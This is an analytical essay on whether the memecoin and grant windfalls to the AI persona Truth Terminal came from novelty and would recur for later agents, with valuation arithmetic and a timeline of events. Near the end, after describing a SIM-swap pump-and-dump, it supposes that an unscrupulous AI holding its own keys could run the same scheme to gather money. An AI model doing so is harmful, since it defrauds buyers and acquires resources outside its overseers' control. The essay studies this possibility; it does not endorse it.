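# Novelty and Attention Windfalls to AI Agent Personas, and Whether They Recur at Scale

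## Truth Terminal, GOAT and the question they raise

Truth Terminal is a chatbot with an account on the social network X. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, launched the account in June 2024. In July, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October, strangers began sending it joke cryptocurrencies, mostly one called GOAT that an anonymous user had created based on its posts. These holdings were soon worth more than a million dollars on paper, and crypto sites called the bot the first AI millionaire.

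The case comes up often in discussions of whether AI systems could gather their own resources. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025), a paper on the harms that could follow from letting AI systems hold crypto, treats it as the most famous real example. It may not be a good example, though. If people paid because they had never seen a chatbot do this before, the thousandth chatbot to try it would probably receive very little, and the sums paid in 2024 are weak evidence of what AI systems could raise in general.

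### Some vocabulary

In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) describe a large language model as a program that generates continuations of a piece of text. A chatbot wraps such a model in a system that takes turns with a user, and they suggest thinking of this as role play, in which the model plays a character in a dialogue. An AI agent persona is an AI system that appears in public as such a character, with a name, a steady voice and a social media account. It often has a wallet too, and people have some control over it.

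A crypto wallet consists of a public address, which receives cryptocurrency, and a secret key, which lets its holder spend it. Anyone can send tokens to an address without the owner's permission, so a wallet can fill up without its owner doing anything. The ledger is public, so anyone can look up what an address holds.

A memecoin is a cryptocurrency that gives its holders no claim on earnings or assets, and its price depends on a joke, a character or a story. On launch sites such as pump.fun, which runs on the Solana blockchain, an anonymous user can create a coin with almost no effort and offer it for trade immediately. People have made millions of them.

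Most of the large numbers in this story are market capitalisations. A coin's market capitalisation is the latest price of one token multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, not a sum that anyone has received or could withdraw. If a coin has a billion tokens, roughly as many as GOAT had, and the last one sold for 40 cents, its market capitalisation is $400 million. If the next buyer pays 41 cents each for a hundred tokens, the figure rises by $10 million, although the buyer has spent only $41.

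### From the Infinite Backrooms to the grant

The timeline in Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* starts on 19 March 2024, when Ayrey opened a website called the Infinite Backrooms, where two copies of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus talked to each other endlessly about the nature of existence. Some of the conversations turned into mock scripture about "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early web. In April Ayrey published a paper, with Claude as co-author, on religions invented by AI systems, using this "Goatse Gospel" as the case study.

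He then trained a second model on this material, using a version of Llama, which anyone can download and modify. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that he had meant to make an AI copy of himself, but a coding mistake filled the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused his requests. The result was Truth Terminal, a crude, attention-seeking, often funny character fixated on goatse. Pirate Wires dates its arrival on X to July, but most other accounts say June, and Blockworks specifies June 17.

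The account had only a few dozen followers when Andreessen found it, according to The Information. On 8 July he posted a call to free the bot, and the two accounts began negotiating in public. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* (2024) reproduces the exchange. After the bot posted a reply declining a purchase, Andreessen proposed a grant instead of an investment and asked what it needed. The bot's reply listed a processor of its own, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security. Andreessen accepted the terms and sent $50,000 in bitcoin. He received no stake or service in return, so the grant was a windfall in the strict sense of money that is neither payment for a service nor a return on the recipient's own investment.

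In the same exchange, the bot also pitched a token that only people who had engaged with the account would be able to buy. Users responded by "farming" the bot, replying to it in bulk in the hope of qualifying. Squiffs recounts in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that the farming slowed steadily over the following months and picked up again only when GOAT appeared.

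### The coin

The forum reconstruction *Truth Terminal* gives a timeline of how the bot came to endorse GOAT. At 10:11 pm on 10 October, the bot posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus. At 11:17 pm, a crypto enthusiast replied with a link to a newly made coin of that name, with the ticker GOAT. At 1:16 am, Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the coin and would buy some, and twelve minutes later it posted its endorsement.

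The Information says that the bot hyped the coin without any prompting from Ayrey, which does not fit this sequence. The minute-by-minute account seems more credible, and in it the bot endorsed GOAT in answer to a question from Ayrey, its maker. Squiffs adds that traders who had already bought GOAT were also coaxing the bot to talk about it.

GOAT started at a market capitalisation of about $4,000 and had reached $19 million when Squiffs wrote. It passed $300 million within six days of launch, according to *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) by the blockchain analysts at Arkham, and $500 million within about ten. It later rose above $1 billion, and Pirate Wires puts it at $1.3 billion.

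Neither Ayrey nor Truth Terminal created GOAT, as Ayrey himself said. But a false story spread quickly that Andreessen had funded an AI, which used the money to launch a cryptocurrency that made a fortune. Protos corrected the story within days in *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024). Andreessen's own firm credits the coin to an anonymous developer in its notes to *Truth Terminal*, a podcast episode by Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), and Arkham reports that Andreessen denied owning any GOAT or having any connection to it.

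A stranger made the coin, traders bid it up, and the gains went mostly to people who bought early and sold in time. The bot supplied the joke and then the publicity. Blockworks put the combined GOAT holdings of Ayrey and the bot at about 0.3% of the supply, all of it gifts. At the coin's $450 million capitalisation at the time, that share was worth about $1.35 million on paper, several hundred times less than the headline figure, and selling the tokens might have raised less.

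Imitators arrived within weeks. Fans and scammers made thousands of memecoins in the bot's honour, Pirate Wires reports, and sent it samples in the hope that it would mention them. Blockworks compared the bot's wallet, which by then held over 300 kinds of token, to a billboard, because anyone checking its contents would see a new coin's name. Sending the bot near-worthless tokens was therefore cheap advertising. The approach worked very well for Fartcoin, another coin taken from the bot's posts. Fortune reported its value at $1 billion in December 2024, and in January it reached $2.4 billion, well above GOAT's own figure.

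Other developers built new personas. *Memes, Markets, and Machines* (2024), which describes an AI system called Zerebro, appeared the same month as GOAT. The paper adopts the Infinite Backrooms as a theme and cites the GOAT endorsement as proof that stories written by an AI can move money. Another project, ai16z, was a crypto investment pool whose name played on that of Andreessen's firm, a16z. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) draws on the price-tracking site CoinGecko, which by late 2025 had a category for AI-agent tokens, cryptocurrencies marketed as tied to a particular AI agent or to a platform for making agents. Their prices had fallen a long way by then.

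### Who chose the posts and who held the keys

Some early coverage described the account as run entirely by AI. Squiffs did so in an opening line, but later quoted Ayrey saying he would have to rethink how the bot handled mentions. Ayrey never claimed the bot was fully autonomous. In posts from 10 July 2024, quoted by International Business Times, he wrote that the bot's tweets were its own, but that he held them in a buffer to check for bigotry and harmful material and was manually loading the posts it would reply to.

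A language model can continue the same text in many different ways. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, Ayrey told Agnew that he selects among these continuations and steers towards the novel ones. This goes well beyond filtering out slurs, and it means the published voice partly reflects his taste, even though the model writes the text.

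It is hard to tell from outside how much Truth Terminal owes to Ayrey. He told The Defiant, in *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, that the bot writes all of its own tweets and that he does not inject messages into its prompts. Blockworks suspected that he had nudged it towards Andreessen, since hundreds of people had been pushing tokens at the bot without success, but offered this as a best guess without direct evidence. The safest reading is that the model produced the wording, while Ayrey controlled much of its input and all of its output.

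There is less doubt about the money. Ayrey said in October 2024 that he controlled the wallet and planned to move it to a legal entity. In January 2025 he set up a foundation through which human custodians can sign contracts on the bot's behalf. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reports that he also arranged a private sale of the bot's Fartcoin, on the condition that the buyer hold the tokens responsibly. Protos concludes that Andreessen knew he was funding a human and that both men were playing up a good story.

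That conclusion seems right about who could spend the money, but it doesn't explain why people sent it. Ayrey had been making experimental projects with language models for months without anyone sending him a fortune, so the character was a large part of what people were paying for.

### The argument and its opponents

The sceptical argument about Truth Terminal's money has three premises:

1. People paid these sums largely because an AI doing this was new.
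2. Such payments shrink as agents of that kind become common.
3. Agents of that kind are becoming common.

Therefore, we cannot expect later agents to receive comparable sums, and the early agents are a poor guide to how much capital AI systems could gather.

Each premise has some initial support. On newness, the Blockworks timeline notes that nearly all of the millions of memecoins on Solana are weak attempts to capitalize on the news, and that GOAT gave buyers a reason to prefer it because AI systems had spent months building its story. Having an AI behind it sets a coin apart only while few other coins have one.

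*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* describes payment systems built for AI agents, including x402, a standard that lets websites charge agents directly in stablecoins (cryptocurrencies pegged to an ordinary currency such as the dollar), and a protocol from Google and a group of payment companies. The paper also lists agents that trade, bet on prediction markets and issue their own coins. This is decent evidence that agents with wallets are becoming more common, but weaker evidence about personas, since a trading program with no public character isn't competing to amuse people.

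The argument depends heavily on how much "largely" means in the first premise. If newness accounted for nine tenths of what people paid, a later agent with the same charm and following could expect a tenth as much, but it could expect nine tenths as much if newness accounted for only one tenth.

On 20 October 2024 the bot posted a misspelled word, "grouops". Dozens of X users decided that a human must be typing, and GOAT fell nearly 60% by the next day before partly recovering. Joke coins swing wildly for many reasons, but the timing suggests that holders cared a great deal whether an AI was the author. It does not show that they cared whether the AI was the first. Demand for real AI authorship could outlast the novelty, just as buyers of handmade pottery still want to know that a person made it.

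The opposing view is that attention keeps finding new objects, and that money follows attention. In Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* the mechanism comes down to one line: "Memecoins turn attention into money." On this view GOAT was one instance of a process that can run again and again. Ayrey described the process to Agnew in much the same way, as a market where "you find novelty, tokenize it, and speculate on it". Any particular joke goes stale, but the supply of jokes does not run out, and a language model can produce new ones faster and more cheaply than any person. Fartcoin is the best early exhibit, because it came after GOAT and grew larger. (It also came out of the same bot's posts, so it shows that one persona could strike twice, and not that a newcomer could match it.)

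People who hold this view can add that Truth Terminal was a weak agent. It could post text, and a human had to do nearly everything else. Arkham expects successors that hire freelancers, pay for their own servers and invest. A more capable agent might study its audience, run many characters at once and drop the ones that fail. If agents improve quickly enough at winning attention, later ones could earn more than the early ones even without novelty, and the sums of 2024 would then be too low to be a good guide.

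Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an agent "of that kind". In October 2024, traders were comparing GOAT with TURBO, a coin from May 2023 that Squiffs describes as the first memecoin an AI had designed and launched. GOAT was therefore not the first memecoin with an AI in its story, and people still bought it. A sceptic can reply that it was the first linked to a chatbot with a voice, a religion and a famous patron. But if every success is classed afterwards as a new kind of first, the claim that novelty explains the money cannot be disproved and does not help predict what the next agent will earn.

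The two views can be tested because they imply different receipts for later personas. If Truth Terminal received money mainly because it was new, a second persona with a similar following should receive far less, however witty it is. If attention was the main reason, receipts should rise and fall with the size of the audience, and the number of earlier bots should make little difference.

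## What the bot received and what it could spend

Reported figures for Truth Terminal's money range from $50,000 to hundreds of millions of dollars. Most are accurate, but they measure different things, and the people in charge of the bot could never have spent more than a small part of the largest amounts. We therefore need to choose which figures to use before comparing its receipts with those of later personas.

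### Gifts, fees and fan income

Someone who pays for a service will probably pay again if it is good. Regular audience income, such as monthly subscriptions and tips from a performer's followers, also tends to repeat. A windfall is neither a fee nor an investment return, and receiving one gives much less reason to expect another, so it matters which of the bot's receipts were windfalls.

International Business Times reported that Ayrey confirmed the arrival of Andreessen's $50,000. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* mislabels the money as a private investment, although Andreessen got no stake in anything. The distinction matters because the prospect of profit is a reason to fund the thousandth agent as well as the first, and a donor who found a bot funny doesn't have that reason.

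The tokens are harder to classify, because people probably sent many of the smaller ones as advertising. The bot hadn't offered to sell advertising, and nobody could hold it to a bargain, so these tokens still count as windfalls. But the senders' motive was commercial and could apply to any account with a big enough audience, new or not.

A gift's value on paper can also be much higher than what the sender gave up. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* describes an extreme case from late October 2024. Fans searching the old conversation logs between the two copies of Claude found an outline for a token called SCOOP, whose imaginary founder wanted to hold half of the supply. Someone promptly created the token and sent that share to the bot's wallet. The gift was worth over $7 million on paper one morning and $4.4 million shortly afterwards. The sender probably gave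 up far less than $7 million, because creating a coin costs almost nothing and half the supply of a brand-new coin is usually cheap to get.

Fartcoin followed a similar path more slowly. According to Squiffs, in *Fartcoin is the Latest Truth Terminal Memecoin to Soar*, early buyers sent part of the supply to the bot's wallet. CoinGape's *Truth Terminal's Fartcoin Soars 62,400%, Hits $25M Holdings* describes the same tokens as a $40,000 investment that became $25 million, but the bot had not invested anything. On these figures, strangers gave it about $40,000 worth of Fartcoin, and the other $24.96 million came from traders bidding up the price.

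The GOAT gift is harder to value because its worth depends on the hour it arrived. At the launch price, 1.93 million GOAT would have cost about $8. Five days later, the same amount was worth over $600,000.

For studying novelty, what the donors gave up is arguably a better measure than the coin's later rise in price, because it shows how much they were willing to pay for the bot to own something. The price rise shows what other people were willing to pay to own the coin themselves. Novelty may explain both, but it would have to do so in different ways.

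### The bot's share of GOAT

The most common mistake in the coverage was to treat GOAT's market capitalisation as the bot's money. Early on, the Substack newsletter amistrongeryet reported that GOAT had reached a market capitalisation of $150 million and that the bot held about $300,000 of it. Blockworks put the bot's wallet at more than $500,000 when the capitalisation was just under $300 million. Arkham's report of 15 October put the capitalisation above $300 million and the bot's GOAT at about $635,000.

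The bot held about 0.19% of the tokens in all three snapshots, so the coin's total value was always roughly 500 times the value of the bot's holding.

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* counts 287,946 wallets that had held Truth Terminal's token. By the end of February 2026, these wallets had gained a combined $24.1 million, but more than half had lost money.

Strangers had sent the bot its GOAT and Fartcoin. In late October, Blockworks still described the bot signing transactions as something in the future, so it could not have bought or sold anything by itself. Some coverage nevertheless presented the gifts as the result of skilful trading. CoinGape's *Truth Terminal Becomes First AI Crypto Millionaire As GOAT Crosses $400M* says the bot turned Andreessen's $50,000 into $1 million through strategic investments in memecoins.

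This matters when using the case to forecast what AI systems can earn. A twentyfold gain from trading would be evidence of a skill that other bots could copy, whereas gifts that rose in price after the bot received them are evidence about donors and markets.

### What a sale would have raised

Even the bot's own share was worth less than its paper value, because selling a token pushes its price down. On many crypto exchanges, the seller trades with a pool, a pot containing some of the token and some dollars (or a cryptocurrency that stands in for them). A common design sets the price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. Someone who adds tokens to the pool takes dollars out, and each extra token fetches a little less than the one before. Ignoring fees, the rule works out to:

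proceeds = dollars in pool × tokens sold ÷ (tokens in pool + tokens sold)

A hypothetical pool holds 12.5 million tokens and $5 million, so the price is $0.40 per token ($5 million ÷ 12.5 million). At that price, a coin with a billion tokens has a market capitalisation of $400 million. If the bot held 1.93 million of these tokens, the amount of GOAT that Arkham found in its wallet, they would be worth $772,000 on paper. Selling them would raise about $669,000 ($5 million × 1.93 ÷ 14.43) and lower the price to about $0.30.

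Now suppose every other holder sells too, so all 987.5 million tokens outside the pool go into it. Together the holders receive about $4.94 million ($5 million × 987.5 ÷ 1,000), although the market capitalisation was $400 million just before they sold. Sales into this pool could never pay out more than the $5 million it started with unless new buyers added money.

Dividing the proceeds by the paper value gives a handy rule for the share that a seller actually gets:

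share realised = tokens in pool ÷ (tokens in pool + tokens sold)

How much of a holding's paper value the bot could realise depends on how large the holding is compared with the pool. In the invented example, the bot would realise 87% of its GOAT's paper value. It would have realised a much smaller share for SCOOP, because it held half of the supply. Even if every other SCOOP token had been in the pool, selling its whole holding would have raised at most half of the paper value. If only a tenth of the supply had been in the pool, the bot would have realised a sixth, or less than $1.2 million of the $7 million.

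The pool formula is a simple model, and real sales could bring in more or less than it predicts. Coins often trade in several places at once, and some traders buy when the price dips, which would help the seller. But anyone could watch this wallet, and the bot's support was a large part of the reason to own these coins, so many holders would probably have sold too if they had seen it selling. The formula leaves out this reaction, which for this bot could easily have been the bigger effect.

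### From $656,000 to $43 million

Humans helped the bot from the beginning. International Business Times reported that after the grant in July 2024, Conor Grogan of the crypto exchange Coinbase offered to help it generate a secure wallet. The Solana wallet that received the memecoins came later. Arkham says that the bot created it after another X user prompted it to, that human intermediaries did the setup, and that tokens came in quickly once the address was public.

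By January 2025 the paper value had grown enormously. Vasileva (2025), in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, put the portfolio at $43 million, spread over more than 500 kinds of token. These are the main public figures for what the bot had:

| Date | What the figure covers | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 | Andreessen's bitcoin (International Business Times) | $50,000 |
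| 15 October 2024 | Whole Solana wallet, including 1.93 million GOAT (Arkham) | about $656,000 |
| Late October 2024 | SCOOP alone, on one morning (Blockworks) | over $7 million, then $4.4 million |
| January 2025 | Whole portfolio (Vasileva) | $43 million |
| 30 November 2025 | "Current AUM", meaning assets under management (*Paper Agents, Paper Gains*) | $17,485 |

In mid-October the wallet was nearly all GOAT, with about $21,000 in other holdings. GOAT passed $800 million in capitalisation within two weeks of its launch. At that point the bot's GOAT would have been worth about $1.5 million, and SCOOP was already worth several times as much.

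More than half of the bot's $43 million in paper wealth in January was a single, little-discussed gift of 90,000 units of a token called BORI, valued at more than $25 million, or nearly $280 per unit. The Fartcoin left after the sale described below made up another $7.4 million. GOAT, the coin that had made the bot famous, made up less than 4% of the total. By Vasileva's figures, the bot then held about 0.5% of the GOAT supply, worth roughly $1.6 million at that week's price.

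Vasileva also says that the bot's keepers could not readily sell the gifts without essentially killing the projects behind them, which is consistent with the pool arithmetic for a wallet full of small coins. She doesn't estimate what the portfolio would have fetched. It seems very unlikely to have been close to $43 million, and less than half of that would not be surprising, given how much depended on BORI.

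### The Fartcoin sale and the foundation

The bot's keepers turned one large holding into money. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) summarises a statement by Ayrey, which says that he and the project's finance committee discussed in early January how to manage the wallet without disturbing the market. They eventually accepted an offer from an anonymous buyer and completed the sale around midday on 21 January. The sale was over-the-counter, meaning that the two sides agreed terms privately and no tokens went through a public pool.

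The sources disagree about the size. Vasileva says that 15 million Fartcoin left the wallet, which at her price of $1.45 would be about $22 million. Amaral (2025), in *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million*, gives the higher figure in that title, but traces the story partly to rumours about a suspected human operator. ChainCatcher's summary gives the conditions of the sale and no price. A buyer who takes 15 million tokens and promises not to dump them would normally want a discount, so the true proceeds may well have been lower than both figures. (Vasileva also has the bot keeping 5.1 billion Fartcoin worth $7.41 million. At $1.45 each this has to mean 5.1 million.)

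Even a private sale moved the public price once people heard about it. Amaral reports a 13% fall in Fartcoin over the following day. CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* reports a fall of over 16%, with GOAT up by about as much. GOAT had good news that day, since Ayrey had put some of the proceeds into it and said he meant to donate his own GOAT to the bot when practical.

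Some of the money may have gone into more GOAT. CoinGape reports that a large trader swapped 902,374 Fartcoin, worth $1.2 million, for 3.07 million GOAT. Vasileva says many people thought the trader was connected to Truth Terminal. If those tokens went to the bot, they would have brought its original 1.93 million GOAT to 5 million, or 0.5% of the supply, which is the share she gives. The match could be a coincidence, but it makes the rumour more believable.

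In the statement that Coinlive (2025) reproduces in translation, Ayrey said his new foundation held all the wallets and intellectual property connected with Truth Terminal. He called the arrangement a temporary guardianship and said the long-term aim was to make the bot an independent entity. According to CoinGape, he had also gathered a council of people to act as the bot's agents and advocates and to serve as its training data.

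Tax was one reason for the new structure. Vasileva says that lawyers looked for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with a huge tax bill based on their paper value. If a tax authority had treated the tokens as Ayrey's income at their market price, he might have owed millions on coins he could not sell for anything near that price.

According to ChainCatcher's summary, the foundation could also afford to hire a team, make grants and buy equipment such as GPUs, the processors that run AI models. The sale probably brought in millions of dollars of real money, and possibly as much as $25 million, so the windfall was not all on paper. But the people running the foundation, rather than the bot, decided how to spend it.

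### The $17,485 figure

Ten months later, *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* reported a treasury of $17,485, about a third of Andreessen's original grant. The treasury probably hadn't lost 99.96% of its value since January, although that figure implies it had.

Falling prices must explain some of the gap. The agent tokens that the paper tracks fell 88% to 99% from their peaks. If the $43 million portfolio had done as badly as the worst of them, it would still have been worth $430,000, about 25 times the listed figure. The bot's more obscure tokens may have done even worse, since a coin with no buyers is worth nothing. But a crash in memecoins does not affect money already taken out of them. If the foundation had kept 1% of the Fartcoin proceeds in dollars, that alone would have been around $200,000.

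Another likely explanation is that the money moved. Vasileva reports that the original wallet sent its remaining Fartcoin to a new address in January, and CoinGape mentions that traders were concerned about an earlier treasury migration. Anyone still watching the old address would have seen only what was left there. A foundation can also keep money in a bank account, which would not appear on a blockchain.

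Researchers would then need to know which addresses to add up. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* says that Truth Terminal described its trades in dashboards or social media posts and gave no on-chain addresses for checking them. Yet the paper later includes Truth Terminal among eleven projects whose treasuries it analyses using public blockchain data. That analysis must have used some address, but it's unclear whether it was the relevant one.

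That later analysis shows Truth Terminal's treasury with a loss at the end of February 2026. This is a profit-and-loss figure, so it doesn't measure what the treasury was worth. A wallet full of free tokens can show a loss because the paper infers trades from daily changes in each balance. It treats a gift coming in as a purchase at that day's price, and a transfer going out as a sale. A loss on this measure means that the tokens were later worth less than on the day they arrived.

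By the same logic, the Fartcoin should appear as a huge gain. It was worth about $40,000 when it arrived, and most of it later left at a value of about $22 million. If the treasury still shows an overall loss, either other gifts lost even more value after they arrived (BORI was large enough to account for this on its own) or the analysis follows a wallet that never held much Fartcoin. The second possibility would also help explain the $17,485.

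The $17,485 was most plausibly what remained in the wallets that researchers could identify. If so, the project held at least that much in November 2025 and may have held much more. The drop from $43 million to $17,485 is therefore poor evidence that windfalls disappear, since most of the $43 million could not be sold and the later figure is probably incomplete.

### What the hackers took

In late October 2024, hackers used the bot's fame to make money. Thuo (2024), in *Truth Terminal founder's X account hacked to promote 'Infinite Backrooms (IB)' token*, reports that they took over Ayrey's personal X account and advertised a fake coin named after his website. They got in through a SIM swap, in which an attacker gets a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card and then receives the security codes for the victim's accounts. The coin reached a market capitalisation of $25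 million, and the hackers made about $600,000 before it fell by 98%.

The hackers took twelve times the amount of Andreessen's grant, and almost as much as the bot's entire wallet had been worth on paper two weeks earlier. Unlike the bot, which could not sell its tokens by itself, they had cash. Their takings were only 2.4% of the coin's peak capitalisation.

The buyers thought they were getting in early on a coin backed by Truth Terminal's creator, not giving money to an AI, and the hackers needed only his account to reach them. So the attention around the bot was worth a lot of money to anyone who could post from the right account and was willing to cheat people. Ayrey could presumably have launched his own coin at any time and made more than the hackers did, since he would not have had to hurry.

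For this reason, the gifts may understate how much money a persona's fame could raise. An AI system that ran its own account, held its own keys and had no scruples could try what the hackers tried. The scheme probably wouldn't work many times, because the 98% crash hurt the people who followed the account most closely, and they would be slower to buy the next coin.

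## What a novelty premium is and how to detect one

People gave money to Truth Terminal, or bought coins linked to it, for many reasons. Some found the bot funny, some wanted publicity for their own tokens, and many hoped to sell later at a higher price. The bot's newness could have mattered a great deal to any of them or not at all, and we cannot tell which from the size of a payment.

The novelty premium is a difference between what happened and what would have happened in a world where such agents were ordinary:

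novelty premium = what people paid − what they would have paid for the same agent had such agents been common

Suppose a donor sends $10 to a funny chatbot, the only one of its kind. If there had been thousands of equally funny chatbots, she would have sent this one $4. The novelty premium is the other $6, or 60% of the gift. Nobody observes the $4, so researchers have to estimate it from other data, such as gifts to a later bot.

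The answer also depends on whether "the same agent" includes the same followers. Truth Terminal grew from a few dozen followers to the 113,000 that Blockworks counted in October 2024, and some of them probably followed it because they had never seen anything like it. If we assume the imaginary common bot has the same 113,000 followers, the formula captures only the extra that each follower gives because the agent is new. If the bot has to find its own followers in a crowded field, the premium also includes the audience that novelty attracted. The second version is more useful for forecasting, since new agents don't start with an audience. Comparing two bots with similar followings measures only the first version, so it probably understates the value of novelty.

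### Other reasons to pay

A person might pay because the posts are good or because an AI wrote them. Someone might buy a coin only to resell it. When the whole market is rising, people pay more for nearly everything in it.

Imaginary cases help separate these reasons. In one, the posts are the same, but everyone knows that a web designer in New Zealand writes them. A fan of the jokes still pays. Someone who cares about AI authorship stops, and so does someone who was paying for novelty, because the author is no longer a new kind of agent. This case therefore separates content from the other two motives, but not authorship from novelty.

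The hundredth identical bot does separate them. An AI still writes the posts, so a person who values AI authorship still has a reason to pay, while a person who wanted to support something new does not. (If the hundredth bot is literally identical, it also repeats the same jokes, and even people who liked them will be bored. A fairer comparison is a bot with different jokes that are just as good.)

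| Reason to pay | Same posts, openly by a human | Hundredth bot, equally funny |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking the posts | Still pays | Still pays |
| Valuing AI authorship | Stops | Still pays |
| Novelty | Stops | Stops |
| Expecting to resell | Depends on later buyers | Depends on later buyers |
| Rising market | Pays while prices rise | Pays while prices rise |

The resale row is awkward because the classification depends on why the buyer expects other people to want the coin. A buyer may find the bot dull and have no taste for novelty, but buy its coin because she expects others to want it. If she expects them to want it because the bot is new, her payment counts towards the novelty premium, since she would not have bought the coin in a world full of bots. If she would have bought any coin whose price was going up, her novelty premium is zero.

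Buyers of this sort had plenty of encouragement. *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven ‘Terminal of Truths’* (Hoang, 2024) mentions a prediction by Arthur Hayes, founder of the crypto exchange BitMEX, that GOAT could reach a market capitalisation of $1 billion. Anyone who believed him and bought at 40 cents a token could hope to multiply their money by two and a half without reading any posts.

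A rising market is easier to account for, at least in principle. If memecoins with no AI theme doubled over the same two weeks, a doubling in an AI coin needs no special explanation. This comparison works less well if the AI coin's success helped push the others up.

The hope of promotion often explains gifts. Resale does not directly explain them, since the giver no longer has the tokens to sell. CoinDesk (2024) reported in mid-October that several communities had sent the bot hundreds of thousands of dollars in memecoins, hoping it would promote their coins as it had promoted GOAT. CryptoSlate's *Autonomous AI agent earns $500,000 in crypto after spurring memecoin movement* attributes the bot's entire crypto holdings at that point to people who wanted to use its influence. That is probably too sweeping, because some senders seem to have been fans, but the motive was clearly common.

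Even if these senders did not care about newness, it could have influenced them indirectly, because it had created an audience and because they lacked other bots to send tokens to.

### What Andreessen was paying for

Andreessen is the one large donor who has explained himself at length. ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024) gives an edited text of the podcast in which he discussed the bot with his business partner, Ben Horowitz. The editors reorganised the conversation and seem to have attributed some of Andreessen's lines to Horowitz, so the general meaning is more reliable than the exact words.

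Andreessen says that he came across the bot around late spring and found it very funny. At first he suspected that Ayrey was a comic genius writing the posts himself, but Ayrey sent him logs of the bot's conversations, which persuaded him that it was real. He considered investing, decided that a random bot was not worth it, and made a research grant instead, which he says amounted to sending the money to Ayrey. He adds that his firm already had a programme of small grants for people doing such experiments.

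So he liked the content and cared whether an AI was producing it. It is less clear that he had established whether one was before he paid. He describes messaging Ayrey privately for a few months, but according to most accounts the bot joined X in June, and the grant came in July. Unless the timeline in the edited text is wrong, he must have done much of the checking after paying.

In this text, Andreessen says the episode was possibly the first instance of AI and cryptocurrency meeting, but his reported remark about having funded "the first bot" does not appear. He made the comment about AI and cryptocurrency in October, after GOAT had soared, so it is weak evidence of why he sent bitcoin in July. His firm's summary, *Truth Terminal*, calls the bot's posts original and often hilarious but does not describe the bot as the first of anything.

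Even when a bot is called "funny", part of its appeal may be novelty. According to ChainCatcher, Andreessen compared the large companies' chatbots to the most annoying schoolteachers combined with the worst human resources staff. A crude, unfiltered bot stood out from those chatbots, and he might never have noticed it if they had all been equally rude.

Most of Marc Andreessen's $50,000 grant was probably a novelty premium in the counterfactual sense, because he probably wouldn't have sent the same amount to the hundredth similar bot. CryptoSlate reports that he described the money on X as an unconditional grant to support independent AI research, and The Information also interpreted it as an attempt to help fund Ayrey's project. People usually fund experiments that nobody has done yet. Andreessen never named novelty as his reason, however.

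This is a judgement about one very rich man, for whom $50,000 is a small sum. The strangers who sent tokens and the traders who bid up GOAT could easily have had a different mix of motives.

### The typo

The "grouops" misspelling of 20 October 2024 gives some evidence about the traders. The Defiant quotes one user who had "never seen an AI make a typo". Hoang reports that GOAT fell from $0.40 to $0.20 in a day, then recovered to $0.33 after Ayrey explained the error. Coinspeaker (2024) gives a low of $0.17 and a recovery to about $0.37. On these figures, GOAT lost 50% to 58% of its price, then regained 65% to 86% of the loss.

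Ayrey said that language models predict what comes next in a text, and that this bot's spelling got worse the longer it read X because it began to imitate the posts. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* quotes him adding that a raw model would produce much more chaos. His explanation is reasonable, since models often continue badly spelled text with more bad spelling.

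A simple calculation shows how much AI authorship might have been worth. Suppose GOAT was worth $0.40 to holders who were sure that an AI wrote the posts, and some lower amount *h* if a human did. If *q* is the probability they gave to a human author, then:

price = (1 − q) × $0.40 + q × h

At a price of $0.20, *h* is at most $0.20, and equals that only if holders were certain that a human was typing. If they thought the chance was 80%, *h* would be $0.15, and at 50% it would be zero. So if doubt about the author was the only cause of the fall, at least half of GOAT's price before the fall depended on an AI being the author.

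Doubt about authorship probably explains only part of the fall. If holders thought there was a 30% chance of a human author, the price should not have fallen below $0.28, even if a human-written GOAT would have been worthless. Any further fall would need another cause, most obviously people selling because they expected others to sell. Memecoin traders often do this, and it would make the authorship premium look larger than it was.

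The Block also reported double-digit falls in several coins the bot had endorsed. Doubts about the bot could explain this, since its endorsement linked the coins, but small coins often fall together, and Fartcoin had just risen sharply.

The recovery has another possible explanation. Around the same time, Ayrey disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT, said he planned to give some of it away, and promised not to trade on his inside knowledge of the bot. This would have reassured holders who worried that he would dump his coins, regardless of who wrote the posts. Still, the fall followed a public argument about authorship and partly reversed after an answer to it, so doubt about who wrote the posts seems likely to have been the main cause.

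Traders could already have known that Ayrey approved the posts. Blockworks had pointed it out that month and doubted that the average person cared. Many holders apparently accepted a human choosing which posts to publish but objected to a human typing them.

None of this isolates novelty, as the donor from earlier shows. She gives $10 to the only bot of its kind and would give $4 to the same bot if such bots were common. Suppose she would give $3 for the same posts by a human. A second donor also gives $10 to the only bot and would give $3 to the human, but would still give $9 if such bots were common. When both learn that a human wrote everything, their gifts fall by the same $7. Lost novelty accounts for $6 of the first donor's drop but only $1 of the second's, and the rest is lost AI authorship.

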